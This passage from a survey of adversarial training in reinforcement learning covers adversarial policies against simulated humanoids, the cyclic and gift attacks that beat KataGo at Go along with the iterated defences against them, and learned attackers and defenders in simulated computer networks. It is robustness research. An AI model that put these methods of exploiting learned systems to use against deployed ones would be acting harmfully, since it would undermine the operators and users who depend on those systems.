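Pinto and colleagues also ran a test much closer to a real attack. They froze the finished policies, trained a new adversary against them, and found that the RARL policies did better than the ordinary ones. They attributed this to the RARL policies' training against similar adversaries. It was an early test with fresh adversaries, but it only compared hardened policies with unprotected ones.

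### Winning by falling over

An adversary that can push a robot's foot at will has powers that no real opponent has. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) studied a more realistic attacker, a second robot that can affect the defender only by moving its own body. The researchers attacked policies that another team had trained and released for two-player games between simulated humanoids. Those policies had learned by a form of self-play, against randomly chosen old versions of their opponents, for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps.

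The attack freezes the defender and trains an adversary against it, using ordinary reinforcement learning to search for a best response. The adversary has no access to the defender's weights. At the end of each episode, it receives a positive reward if it wins and a negative one if it loses or draws. Gleave and colleagues trained each adversary for 20 million time steps, less than 3% of the number used to train the defender. Each adversary's training took about eight hours on four processor cores.

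In the game You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. Against a runner whose policy was frozen, a normal blocker won about 48% of episodes and the adversary won about 87%. The adversary never stood up but collapsed into a contorted position, and the runner fell over without the two touching.

To find out why, Gleave and colleagues blinded the runner to the blocker's movements by replacing the blocker's observed position with a fixed, typical starting position. The blinded runner beat the adversary 99% of the time, but blinding it raised a normal blocker's win rate to 78%. So the adversary's wins depended on the runner seeing its movements. A blocker that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of the time, so unfamiliar behaviour alone was not enough to beat the runner.

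The trick depends on the game's rules. In sumo, a player that falls over loses at once, so the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring instead. One of three defenders fell over in 88% of episodes while trying to tackle it, but the adversary's win rates against the other two were only 62% and 45%, lower than those of normal opponents. The adversary did poorly in sumo between four-legged "ant" robots. Gleave and colleagues suggest that defenders are easier to attack when the adversary controls more of what they observe. A defender observes 24 numbers for a humanoid opponent's joint positions and 15 for an ant's. But the two robots differ in many other ways, so this comparison is only weak support.

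### Fine-tuning against the adversary

The obvious defence is to train the runner further against the adversary that beats it. Gleave and colleagues tried two versions of this in You Shall Not Pass. One runner trained only against the adversary, while the other faced either the adversary or a normal blocker, chosen at random at the start of each episode.

Both runners learned to beat the adversary, whose win rate fell from 87% to about 10%. But the runner trained against the adversary alone forgot how to play against a normal blocker, because its new training never rewarded it for getting past an opponent that stayed standing. Losing an old skill while learning a new one is called catastrophic forgetting. The second runner, which also trained against normal blockers, avoided most of this loss, but the normal blocker still won 57% of episodes against it, up from 48% against the original runner.

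Gleave and colleagues then froze the two hardened runners and trained a new adversary against each. The new adversaries won at least as often as the first adversary had against the original runner, and they could beat the original runner too. They used a different method from the first adversary, lying flat on the ground and tripping the runner up.

Fine-tuning seems to have stopped attacks that rely on confusing the runner and forced the new adversaries to make physical contact, but that difference would not matter to an attacker who only wants to win. The result is strong evidence that learning to beat one learned adversary does not make a defender robust to the next.

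Gleave and colleagues hardened only one runner, in one game, for one round, so their result doesn't show what more rounds would do. A humanoid on the floor may have only a limited number of ways to stop a runner. Gleave and colleagues thought a larger version of the defence was promising, with new agents continually joining a pool of opponents and long training against each fixed opponent. Tseng and colleagues later tested repeated rounds in Go.

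### A population of adversaries

Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) argued in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* that the trouble comes from training against only one adversary. They imagine a robot learning to walk east while an adversary controls the wind. If the wind always comes from the north, the robot learns to lean north and may topple when the wind drops or turns. A second adversary can exploit that habit by making the wind blow from the south. With enough adversaries, the robot has to learn a walk that is safe in either wind.

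In terms of the min-max problem, RARL looks for one policy on each side, while the general problem allows each side to randomise over whole policies. Let *h*(θ, ω) be the defender's expected reward when it has parameters θ and the adversary has parameters ω, and let *p* and *q* be the two sides' distributions over policies. The general problem is then

$$\max_{p}\;\min_{q}\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim p}\,\mathbb{E}_{\omega\sim q}\,\big[h(\theta,\omega)\big].$$

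As with the two doors, the best solution may require randomising, which standard adversary policies can't do properly. They add independent noise to each action, so they can produce gusts that cancel out on average, but not a strong north wind for one whole episode and a strong south wind for the next.

Vinitsky and colleagues therefore trained the defender against *n* adversaries, drawing one at random at the start of each episode. Their objective was

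$$\max_{\theta}\;\min_{\phi_1,\dots,\phi_n}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}h(\theta,\phi_i).$$

Under this objective as written, training against extra adversaries has no benefit. For any fixed defender, every adversary does the most damage by playing a best response, so the minimum of the average is the same as the minimum for one adversary. Any benefit in practice must come from imperfect training, in which adversaries with different random starting weights find different weaknesses. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that they have no compelling theory of why populations help.

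To test for overfitting, Vinitsky and colleagues swapped adversaries between training runs that differed only in their random seed. A defender trained against one adversary did well against that adversary but very badly against one from any other run, while a defender trained against three held up against the adversaries from every run. These were held-out attacks, since each had learned to beat some other defender, but the researchers didn't train a new adversary against the finished defender. They also point out that the adversaries in a population might just have been weaker.

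Tests on changed physics address that concern. The next table gives the average reward over eight held-out combinations of friction, with ten training runs for each method. The last column shows domain randomisation, a simpler method that trains the robot on random values of mass and friction without an adversary.

| Robot | No adversary | One adversary | Three | Five | Random physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
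| Hopper | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 | 1,636 |
| Half-Cheetah | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 | 3,656 |
| Ant | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 | 3,613 |

The population helped the hopper a great deal but barely helped the ant. Random physics worked best on both of those robots, but on Half-Cheetah it did worse than no protection, because the policy concentrated on low-friction surfaces at the expense of the rest. In separate tests on the hopper, a single adversary lowered the reward slightly, from 1,182 to 1,094. Pinto and colleagues had found a clear benefit from one adversary, and Vinitsky and colleagues suspect this was because that adversary pushed at carefully chosen points.

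Adding adversaries did not always improve robustness. Vinitsky and colleagues tried up to eleven on the hopper, and the reward peaked at about three. They kept the total simulated experience constant, so each adversary in a larger population trained on less of it. That may explain the decline, though they did not establish this.

### Counting the attacker's training steps

In *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (2022), Czempin and Gleave removed that limit by training every opponent for as long as the defender. With *n* opponents, this takes *n* + 1 times as many training steps as training the defender alone. They also tested the finished defenders against fresh adversaries, which Vinitsky and colleagues had not done.

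They measured robustness by the number of training steps a new adversary needs before it outperforms the frozen defender. This count can distinguish between two defenders even if both eventually lose, whereas a win rate after a fixed amount of training shows only whether an attack of that size succeeds.

The main experiment used Laser Tag, a game in which two players move around a grid with obstacles and score points by hitting each other with a beam of light. The defenders trained for 25 million steps, either by self-play or against a population of 20, 40, 60 or 80 opponents. New adversaries overtook the self-play defenders after fewer than 15 million steps of training on average. They tended to need more steps against defenders trained with larger populations, though the results were noisy and the gains got smaller. Against defenders trained with 80 opponents, they needed almost twice as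 many steps as against the self-play defenders.

This defence requires far more training than it forces on the attacker. Training with 80 opponents took about 2 billion steps (81 × 25 million), but raised the training an attacker needs to less than 30 million steps. Czempin and Gleave argue that the overhead is often tolerable, because a developer usually has more computing power than an attacker and may be able to limit how often outsiders can query the system. The limit on queries matters more, since an attacker with a copy of the defender can train against it indefinitely.

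The comparison also depends on when the adversary stops training. Adversaries that kept training up to 50 million steps did worse and worse on average against the self-play defenders but went on to beat the population-trained ones, so self-play looked safer by the end. Czempin and Gleave suspect that training an adversary against a self-play defender is unstable. A real attacker would save its best version along the way, so such a decline would not really protect the defender.

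The result was different in the other game, Simple Push. Two players move on a plane with two landmarks, one of which is the target, and each tries to be closer to the target than its opponent. Only one player knows which landmark is the target, so the other has to work it out by watching. Attacks failed at first. Czempin and Gleave then let each player send its opponent any of 50 meaningless symbols, which an ideal player would ignore. An adversary in the role of the informed player could now confuse its opponent, and it earned almost twice as much reward as a normal informed player.

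Training the uninformed player against two opponents removed most of this weakness. To do better than a normal opponent, adversaries then had to train for at least as many steps as the defender had. Training against 4, 8 or 16 opponents was not clearly better than training against two.

The finding that robustness rises with population size comes from one game, with five defenders trained by each method. The second game supports only the weaker claim that two opponents are better than one, and the researchers had created the weakness in that game by adding a channel for it. The fresh adversaries also used the same learning algorithm as the training opponents, which probably made them easier to prepare for. Czempin and Gleave suspect that the number of opponents a defender needs depends more on how many broad strategies the game allows than on how many states are possible. If so, we can't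 infer from either game how many opponents a humanoid would need.

*Reinforcement Learning: From Algorithms To Foundation Models* (2026) provides some evidence from a larger game, the fighting game Street Fighter, by testing policies against newly trained attackers. Two population methods produced policies that were harder to exploit than one trained only in single-player mode. But based on attacks by both learned policies and people, it concludes that existing methods still struggle to learn play that nobody can exploit.

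Games with more than two parties add another difficulty. *PATROL* uses the same leader-and-follower model as the federated-learning defence. It works against a single adversary in a zero-sum game, according to *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Its theory does not cover the attacks in that paper, which involve several agents.

### Newly trained adversaries in recent work

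Recent work on single robots has returned to adversaries that apply forces or tamper with what the robot senses. Training on random disturbances remains a weak substitute for training against a learned adversary. In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Planetary Landing* (2026), a simulated spacecraft trained on random disturbances landed less precisely when an adversary chose disturbances within the same limits. Further training against the adversary restored some of the precision, but the reported comparison does not include a new adversary trained against the retrained spacecraft.

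Much of the research concerns how strong the training adversary should be. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) explains that in RARL the adversary can learn faster than the defender, which makes the disturbances too aggressive and training unstable. *Keep on Going* (2025), on humanoid robots, warns that the adversary may instead stop improving if it is rewarded only for lowering the defender's reward, so that the defender overfits to a weak attack. It therefore also rewards the adversary for causing safety failures.

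*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the strength of the attack from moment to moment. In the paper's example, a disturbance that is harmless to a robot in an open field can make a narrow bridge impossible to cross, and the robot learns nothing from a task it can't do. The method therefore limits the attack so that a chosen fraction of the reward at stake remains achievable. Policies trained this way coped with a wider range of disturbances than policies trained at one fixed attack strength.

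Several groups now test their defences against fresh adversaries. With this test, *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (2023) found that training against a population, or "herd", of adversaries gave more protection than training against RARL's single one. The method updated only the most damaging members of the herd. A version that updated all of them performed badly even against the worst of its own training adversaries, so the benefit depends on how the population is trained as well as on its size.

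Two later papers report better results than RARL on a simulated walking robot. Against a new adversary, the RARL policy earned an average reward of 258, compared with 300 for the method in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) and 342 for *UACER* (2025). The gain from 258 to 300 is hard to interpret because the spread over five runs was about 50 for both methods, and it is unclear what that spread measures. The two papers print identical figures for RARL, but *UACER* calls the spread a standard error, while Wu and colleagues call it a standard deviation. With five runs, the averages would be less than half as uncertain if the spread is a standard deviation than if it is a standard error. Neither paper reports attacks on a policy trained without an adversary, so their results don't show how much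 protection adversarial training gives.

The most thorough test gives reason to doubt earlier claims of robustness. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) tested every defence against 2,328 learned attackers that slightly alter a robot's observations. Earlier studies had typically used between 30 and 200. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses 2,328 attackers and trains them separately for each defender, so each defender faces fresh adversaries.

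Two of the six defences, SA-ATLA and PA-ATLA, train the robot against a learned attacker in alternating phases, much as RARL does. On HalfCheetah, the strongest attack cut SA-ATLA's reward from 5,401 to 343 and PA-ATLA's from 4,294 to 1,934. Another defence penalises the policy for reacting strongly to small changes in its input, and trains no attacker. Its reward fell only from 4,903 to 3,796 on HalfCheetah, but from 6,129 to 401 on Walker2D. Andam and colleagues' own method, which also trains no attacker, had the highest worst-case reward on all three robots they tested, but it still lost more than half its reward on Walker2D. They chose the settings for every defence using the same attackers that produced the final scores, so these figures probably overstate the robustness of all six somewhat.

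They also found out why small tests mislead. They trained one kind of attacker with 432 different settings against each of six defences, and the strongest 5% of settings hardly overlapped from one defence to the next. An attacker tuned to beat one defence may therefore fail against another that is just as weak, and a researcher who reuses the old settings may wrongly report that the new defence is robust.

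Averages can also be misleading. In one of their comparisons, the policy with the best average reward across attackers failed catastrophically against a few of them. Czempin and Gleave averaged over 15 adversaries for each kind of defender, so their curves could hide such failures. However, searching for the worst case takes a lot of computation. Testing six defences took Andam and colleagues about 8,292 hours of processor time per robot, even though the policies had only two layers of 64 neurons.

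## Go: a superhuman program retrained against its attackers

The simulated humanoids that fell over in front of a collapsing opponent played below human level, so their lack of skill may have made them easy to attack. Wang, Gleave and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023) by attacking KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Their adversary beat it in 97% of games, even though KataGo plays better than the best human professionals. KataGo's developer, David Wu, then began training the program against the attack. Tseng and colleagues tested that defence and two of their own.

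Go is a likely place for adversarial training to produce a robust defender, if it can do so anywhere. An adversary can only place a stone on a legal point or pass, whereas someone attacking a language model can write anything. KataGo is also already superhuman, and becoming robust need not make its ordinary play worse, as it may for an image classifier. Go has no hidden information, so a perfect player would never have to randomise, and its best strategy would hold up against every opponent. The defenders also had a clear first target, an attack so simple that novices can easily learn to stop it.

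### A ring of stones

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossing points of a 19 × 19 grid, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. Connected stones of one colour form a group. A player who occupies every empty point next to an opponent's group captures it and removes it from the board.

The cyclic attack begins when KataGo surrounds a small group of the adversary's stones, joining its own stones into a ring. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside, as the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, explains. The empty points next to the ring gradually run out. KataGo has many chances to save the ring, usually by capturing the small group inside, but it misses them. The adversary fills the last empty point and captures the whole ring, which is usually large enough to decide the game.

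According to Tseng and colleagues, an amateur would find the right defence almost every time. Amateurs can also beat the adversary, because it plays badly apart from this one attack, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. Wang and colleagues report that human experts can learn the attack and use it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

### Learning to beat a frozen program

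KataGo chooses its moves with a neural network and a search. The network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning from a given position. The search uses this output to explore possible continuations. Each step of the search is called a *visit*, and more visits per move make KataGo stronger but slower. Tseng and colleagues put the threshold for superhuman play at 64 visits. Some attacks that work at 512 visits almost never work at 4,096, so a win rate is hard to interpret without the visit count.

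Wang and colleagues trained their adversary against a frozen defender, as Gleave and colleagues had done with the humanoids. The adversary learned in much the same way as KataGo had, except that it played KataGo instead of itself and learned only from its own moves. It could also submit any position to KataGo's network and read the output, but had no access to the weights.

An ordinary Go program searches as if its opponent would play the way it does. The adversary instead used its access to KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies during its search, so it could find plans that would work against KataGo but fail against any other opponent. These predictions were only approximate, because they left out KataGo's own search. In the evaluations below, the adversaries always used 600 visits per move, and the visit counts given are the defender's.

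An untrained adversary would almost never beat KataGo at full strength, so the adversary first trained against old, weak versions and moved on to stronger ones with more search as its win rate rose.

The first adversary trained this way won 99.9% of games against KataGo with no search by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early. When they repeated the training against the patched program, they got the cyclic attack, which won 97% of games at 4,096 visits and 72% at ten million.

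### Training on hand-made positions

Wu defended KataGo by starting some of its training games from positions in which a cyclic attack was already under way. From December 2022, 0.08% of its games against itself began from positions he had written by hand. The share grew to a few tenths of a percent as online players found other versions of the attack. The original adversary soon stopped winning.

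Retraining the adversary made the attack work again. Wang and colleagues won 47% of games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues then attacked the December 2023 network, which had received more than twice as much adversarial training. Their cyclic adversary won 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536.

The researchers also trained an adversary from an early version that had not yet learned the cyclic attack, hoping it would find a different attack. It found the "gift attack", in which KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones. KataGo then needs to take one stone back but can't, because Go's superko rule forbids moves that would repeat an earlier board position. Some of the adversary's stones that had seemed lost then survive, which is disastrous for KataGo. The attack won 91% of games at 512 visits but became much less effective with more search.

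Wu explained the mistake in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' summary of their work. The same shape occurs in real games, where it is usually harmless because the stones were played in a different order. The network's predictions for these positions hardly depend on which superko rule applies, so it has probably learned that the shape is safe without learning the rare exception. The blunder becomes clear within two or three moves, so a little more search prevents it.

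In February 2024, Wu added positions from both new attacks to KataGo's training. Against the May 2024 network, the gift attack won none of 200 games at 512 visits, and the cyclic adversary won 3% of games at 4,096 visits, down from 65%. But Tseng and colleagues trained another cyclic adversary against this network, and that adversary won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536.

The new adversary builds a larger, longer ring. It also won 35% of games against the older December network at 65,536 visits, compared with 27% for the adversary trained to beat that network. The December network therefore already had this weakness, but the adversary trained against it had learned to exploit a different one.

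### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu's defence depended on people to supply the positions. Tseng and colleagues replaced them with a learned attacker and repeated two steps for nine rounds, starting from the original KataGo network and the original cyclic adversary:

1. Freeze the latest adversary and train the defender. The defender plays 18% of its games against this adversary and the rest against itself, until its win rate stops rising.
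2. Freeze the defender and train the adversary further, until it wins most games at a chosen visit count or uses up its computing budget.

The self-play games were meant to keep the defender from forgetting ordinary Go, the way the humanoid runner forgot how to get past a standing blocker. In preliminary tests, a defender often became much weaker when a fifth or more of its training data came from games against the adversary. Even with the chosen mixture, the original network beat the final defender in 66% of games when both used 4,096 visits. This training method seems to have produced a trade-off between robustness and ordinary strength, though Go may not require one.

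The defenders quickly learned to beat the adversaries they trained against, winning more than 95% of games at 256 visits. They also kept beating all the earlier adversaries instead of cycling as in the two-door game, probably because their training data still included games from every earlier round. In this respect the procedure resembled fictitious play more than simple alternation.

After the ninth round of defence, Tseng and colleagues trained the ninth adversary against the finished defender. It won 59% of games when the defender used 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536, although it had trained only against versions using up to 512. Its attack was another ring, around a small, diamond-shaped group. A person who could stop one of these attacks could almost certainly stop the others.

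An outsider could not easily have trained the ninth adversary, because it had already trained through eight earlier rounds against successive defenders. For a more realistic test, Tseng and colleagues took the early version that had led to the gift attack and trained it against the final defender alone. It used less than 5% of the defender's training compute and won 81% of games at 512 visits, but 4% at 4,096. Another adversary, which started from the original cyclic adversary, won 91% at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096.

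So the nine rounds did help. The original adversary had won 97% of games at 4,096 visits against the original network, and neither outsider came close to that against the hardened one. But the ninth adversary shows that attacks which work at high visit counts still exist, and an outsider might find one with more training. The original adversary itself made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against KataGo with a great deal of search. (A GPU-day here is a day of computing on one V100, an Nvidia data-centre chip.)

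The fifth, sixth and eighth adversaries in the series did poorly at 16 or more visits against the defenders they were trained to beat. If the researchers had stopped after the eighth round and relied on their latest adversary, they might have concluded that the defence worked. The ninth adversary beat all the earlier defenders, including those three, even at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues think the weaker adversaries had got stuck refining the first attack that somewhat worked.

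### Replacing the network

KataGo's network at the time was convolutional, meaning that each layer combines information from neighbouring points on the board. In a comment on *Go has been un-solved*, Wu suggested that this design was partly responsible. A convolutional network can estimate how many empty points surround a group by passing counts from stone to stone. A simple version of this procedure would work in more than 99.9% of cases, so training would rarely correct its errors on ring-shaped groups. Wu was more than 70% confident that the main cause was this kind of network combined with a shortage of training examples.

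Tseng and colleagues tested the first half of the explanation by training a Go program with a vision transformer, a network whose layers can directly combine information from distant parts of the board. The program learned only by playing itself. By their estimate, it reached the level of top human players at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals.

The transformer lost 78% of games to a retrained cyclic adversary at 65,536 visits. Even the original adversary, which had never trained against a transformer, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. Convolution therefore can't be the only cause of the vulnerability, although Tseng and colleagues leave open the possibility that a much deeper transformer would do better. This transformer had no adversarial training, so the result doesn't show how well an adversarially trained one would resist.

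### What the attacks cost

The next table shows how much compute each new adversary needed. The total includes the compute used for any earlier adversary it started from, and the last column excludes it.

| Defender | New adversary | Total GPU-days | Share of defender's total | GPU-days added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 1,865 | 6% | 1,697 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,476 | 13% | 1,098 |
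| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, larger ring | 3,671 | 9% | 293 |
| After nine rounds | Ninth adversary | 7,337 | 26% | 1,005 |
| After nine rounds | From the early version | 1,401 | 5% | 1,237 |
| After nine rounds | From the original cyclic adversary | 2,434 | 9% | 211 |
| Transformer | Cyclic | 2,632 | 467% | 409 |

An attacker who already has one good adversary can sometimes make another with very little extra compute. The larger-ring attack took 293 extra GPU-days, 0.7% of the compute used to train the May 2024 network. The transformer is the only defender that took less compute to train than its attacker, because Tseng and colleagues trained it for only 563 GPU-days.

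The percentages somewhat understate how much compute the attacks took, because most of the defender's total was ordinary training in Go. Of the 28,296 GPU-days behind the nine-round defender, 21,681 went into the original KataGo network. The nine rounds added about 4,400, including the adversaries that the defender trained against. The adversary that started from the early version took 1,401 GPU-days, about a third as many as the nine rounds.

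Within the nine rounds, however, training the adversaries took about 18 times as much compute as training the defenders (5,114 GPU-days compared with 282). For example, the fourth adversary took 1,195 GPU-days to train, and the next defender learned to beat it in 12.

Defending against a known attack therefore takes few resources, which helps a developer who can respond to attacks as they appear. But a developer who wants a robust system before deployment must spend resources on finding attacks as well as defending against them, and an attacker needs only one that the developer missed. Tseng and colleagues conclude that attackers have the advantage, though their defences did increase the resources needed for a successful attack.

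### Why new rings keep working

According to Wu's comment on *Beyond the Board*, the ring attacks vary in too many ways for training to cover them one at a time. A ring can be large or small and tightly or loosely connected, and the group inside it can be safe, doomed or undecided. Either group may have many or few empty points around it. Any of these details can change the right move, and they combine into an enormous number of situations.

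Ordinary fights between groups vary just as much, but KataGo sees many of them when it plays itself. Rings are rare in self-play, and what KataGo learns from other fights doesn't carry over to them well enough. Wu expects any one adversary to find one or two of the resulting weaknesses, more or less by chance, and then exploit those without looking for the rest. This mode collapse limits the defence, because the defender only learns about the weaknesses its adversary found.

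The adversary that beat the December 2023 network built almost the same shape inside the ring every time. Tseng and colleagues suspect that it had to specialise because hardening the network had left fewer attacks that worked. If so, each round of defence removes some attacks, but nobody knows how many remain.

Tseng and colleagues also suspect self-play. A program that only plays a copy of itself faces an opponent with the same weaknesses. If neither copy can attack a ring, neither loses by building one, and both can learn to judge groups in a way that fails badly on rings. Their transformer was trained in the same style as KataGo and shared its weakness, despite being a different type of network. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, since the cause could also lie in deep learning more generally.

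Because known attacks take so little computation to defend against, Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust. The main obstacle is the computation needed to find them. One way to reduce it is latent adversarial training, which disturbs the network's internal activity directly instead of searching for moves that would have the same effect. They leave it to future work to test whether protection against such disturbances would carry over to real games.

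Other schemes might find the attacks during ordinary training, for example by playing the program against a population of strategies, as Lanctot and colleagues proposed. Another candidate is the method behind DeepNash, a program that plays the board game Stratego, because the method is designed to reach an equilibrium that no opponent can exploit. Tseng and colleagues also suggest updating the defender while an adversary is still learning to beat it, much as the federated-learning server keeps adapting after its clients connect. They tested only frozen defenders, so their results don't show whether this would work.

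### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

KataGo has since moved to transformers to gain strength and efficiency. According to its update log, the first official version to support them came out on 29 July 2026, and the main training run began switching to them in late August. By mid-September the developers reported that training was fast and healthy, but they suspected that a training problem was still holding the new networks back.

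People can still beat KataGo when they have a handicap and more time to think. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, lost his first game against it and won the next two, according to *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다* (권, 2026) in the Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo. Shin had a two-stone handicap, worth about 17 points at the start, according to a Chinese newspaper report, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (羊城晚报, 2026). He also had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during his turns. In the second game, he chose an opening that settled much of the board early and then protected his lead. That is good ordinary Go, so the match measures KataGo's normal strength and is only weak evidence of how well it resists trained adversaries.

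KataGo's own ratings don't measure that resistance either. They come from games between KataGo networks, so a blind spot that all the networks share would hardly affect the ratings. The original adversary won a few games against a transformer it had not encountered in training, which suggests that such blind spots can persist when the network design changes. The new networks may do better than that transformer if their training includes the ring positions that Wu and others collected, but the update log contains no mention of cyclic attacks and no results of tests against a newly trained adversary.

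## Computer networks: automated defenders facing attackers they have not met

A program that defends a computer network has less information than one that plays Go, which sees the whole board and knows every legal move. The network defender works from alerts, some of them false, and has to infer where an intruder is and what it will do next. Researchers have trained such defenders by reinforcement learning for several years, nearly always in simulators and usually against attackers that follow a script. A defender trained against a script may learn to counter only that script and do badly against attackers that behave differently.

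### A network as a game

Many of these studies use the CAGE challenges, public competitions that run on a simulator called CybORG. *Beyond CAGE* (Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues, 2022) describes the second challenge. Its network has one part for users' computers, one for company servers, and one that contains a critical "operational server". The attacker, or red agent, starts with a foothold on a user's computer. Each turn it can scan for other machines, break into one, gain administrator rights there, or disrupt a machine it controls. The defender, or blue agent, can monitor the network, examine a machine, remove malicious software, restore a machine to a clean state, or set up a decoy service. A third program imitates ordinary users and sets off false alarms.

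The defender's total reward is never above zero. According to *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the defender loses 0.1 points per turn for each ordinary machine on which the attacker has administrator rights, and 1 point per turn for each server. It also loses 10 points when the attacker disrupts the operational server, and 1 point when it restores a machine. Restoring a user's computer therefore loses as many points as leaving it under the attacker's control for ten turns, so a defender can't simply restore everything at the first alarm. A baseline that only restores machines lost 824 points in total over the competition's tests, while the winning entry lost 55.

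The challenge has two active scripted attackers. B-line is given the network's layout and goes straight to the operational server. Meander has to explore the network, and it takes over each part before moving to the next.

### Changing the script

Wolk and colleagues entered six learned defenders in the competition, and one came second. They then tested all six against RandomMeander, an attacker that none had trained on. They made RandomMeander by removing Meander's rule against attacking machines it had already taken, which applied even if the defender had since restored them. RandomMeander wastes turns on machines it still holds but also returns to machines it has lost. The table gives average losses over 100-turn games.

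| Defender | Loss to Meander | Loss to RandomMeander | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore-only rule (not learned) | 192.6 | 175.2 | −9% |
| Vote of 37 models | 19.5 | 26.8 | +38% |
| Vote of 7 models | 19.8 | 26.3 | +33% |
| One model, trained on different set-ups in turn | 18.2 | 24.7 | +35% |
| Similar training, with a learned representation of actions | 24.3 | 27.0 | +11% |
| One model, attackers mixed at random | 22.8 | 37.5 | +65% |
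| Two-tier model | 57.9 | 42.1 | −27% |

RandomMeander is a less efficient attacker than Meander, and the restore-only rule lost less to it. Five of the six learned defenders lost more to RandomMeander than to Meander, so they must have relied on something particular to Meander. The sixth, a two-tier model in which one policy chooses an action and another chooses the machine, lost less. Wolk and colleagues suggest that it may be more robust because it is less closely tuned to each attacker. But it was still the worst of the six against RandomMeander, so its improvement mainly reflects how badly it had done against Meander.

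The losses were small in absolute terms, and every learned defender still did far better than the restore-only rule. However, RandomMeander was not designed to beat these defenders, and Wolk and colleagues infer that a more damaging strategy may exist.

Other tests with scripted attackers gave better results. In *Learning automated defense strategies using graph-based cyber attack simulations*, Nyberg and Johnson trained defenders against different search strategies, including one that picks targets at random and one that takes the shortest path to them. They found that the defenders could generalise to strategies not used in training. In *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025), a defender trained against both B-line and Meander did slightly better against Meander than one trained against Meander alone, which suggests that varied training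 can help even against a familiar opponent. However, these scripted attackers were at most held out of training, and none was a fresh adversary.

### Two learned attackers with different aims

*Towards Attacker Type Agnostic Cyber Defense Agents* (Galinkin, Pountourakis and Mancoridis, 2025) replaced the scripts with learned attackers. Its simulator, YAWNING TITAN, represents a network as a graph of connected machines, each with its own probability of being compromised by an ordinary attack. The attacker can attack a neighbouring machine, use a "zero-day" exploit that works even on a secure one, move, wait, or end the game and collect its reward. The defender can scan, make a machine harder to attack, restore it, cut it off from the network or reconnect it. The defender's sensors detect 60% of the attacker's activity and raise false alarms about 10% of harmless activity.

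The two attackers have the same actions but different goals, like the attacker types in the federated-learning game. The ransomware attacker earns a reward for controlling at least 80% of the network. The espionage attacker earns a reward only for taking data from a single valuable machine.

The attacker and defender learned by self-play, each with its own neural network and partial view of the game. One defender faced only the ransomware attacker, and another faced only the espionage attacker. A third faced one of the two, chosen at random, in each training round. The fourth also faced both, but had a manager that periodically chose between two lower-level policies.

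The two defenders that trained against both attackers won the most games on average, but only about 17%. No defender won more than 31% of games against ransomware or 4.6% against espionage. The espionage specialist had the highest average reward against espionage but did very poorly against ransomware. Galinkin and colleagues attribute the low win rates partly to the imperfect sensors.

Galinkin and colleagues' results support training a defender against several types of attacker when it will meet those same types later. The results give much weaker support to the paper's conclusion that defenders trained against one type can transfer their skills to another. The evidence for transfer is mostly that different defenders' scores had similar distributions, which is hard to interpret because all the defenders usually lost. The paper also reports no test in which a new attacker trained against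 a finished defender.

### The double oracle algorithm

A defender trained by self-play may forget how to beat earlier attackers. The double oracle algorithm keeps the strategies it has found and works out how best to mix them. *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Moving Target Defense* (2019) combined it with deep reinforcement learning to train a defender that keeps changing the system's configuration. *An Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of Autonomous Cyber-Defence Agents* (Palmer, Swaby and colleagues, 2025) used it to train and evaluate network defenders.

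The algorithm starts with a few strategies for each side. *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* (2026) describes a loop of three steps:

1. Solve the game as if the known strategies were the only ones. The solution is an equilibrium, which gives each side a mixture of its strategies.
2. For each side, find a best response to the other side's mixture, searching all possible strategies. The procedure that does this is the "oracle".
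3. Add any new best responses to the known strategies and repeat. If there are none, stop.

If each side in the two-door example starts out knowing only about door 1, the first solution is for the attacker to try door 1 and the defender to guard it. The attacker's best response is door 2, so it adds that door to its list. In the new solution the attacker always uses door 2, so the defender's best response is to guard door 2, which it adds to its own list. With both doors on both lists, the solution is to guard door 1 three-quarters of the time, and neither side can do better. The algorithm reaches this answer after solving the game three times, whereas fictitious play was still oscillating around it after 200 rounds.

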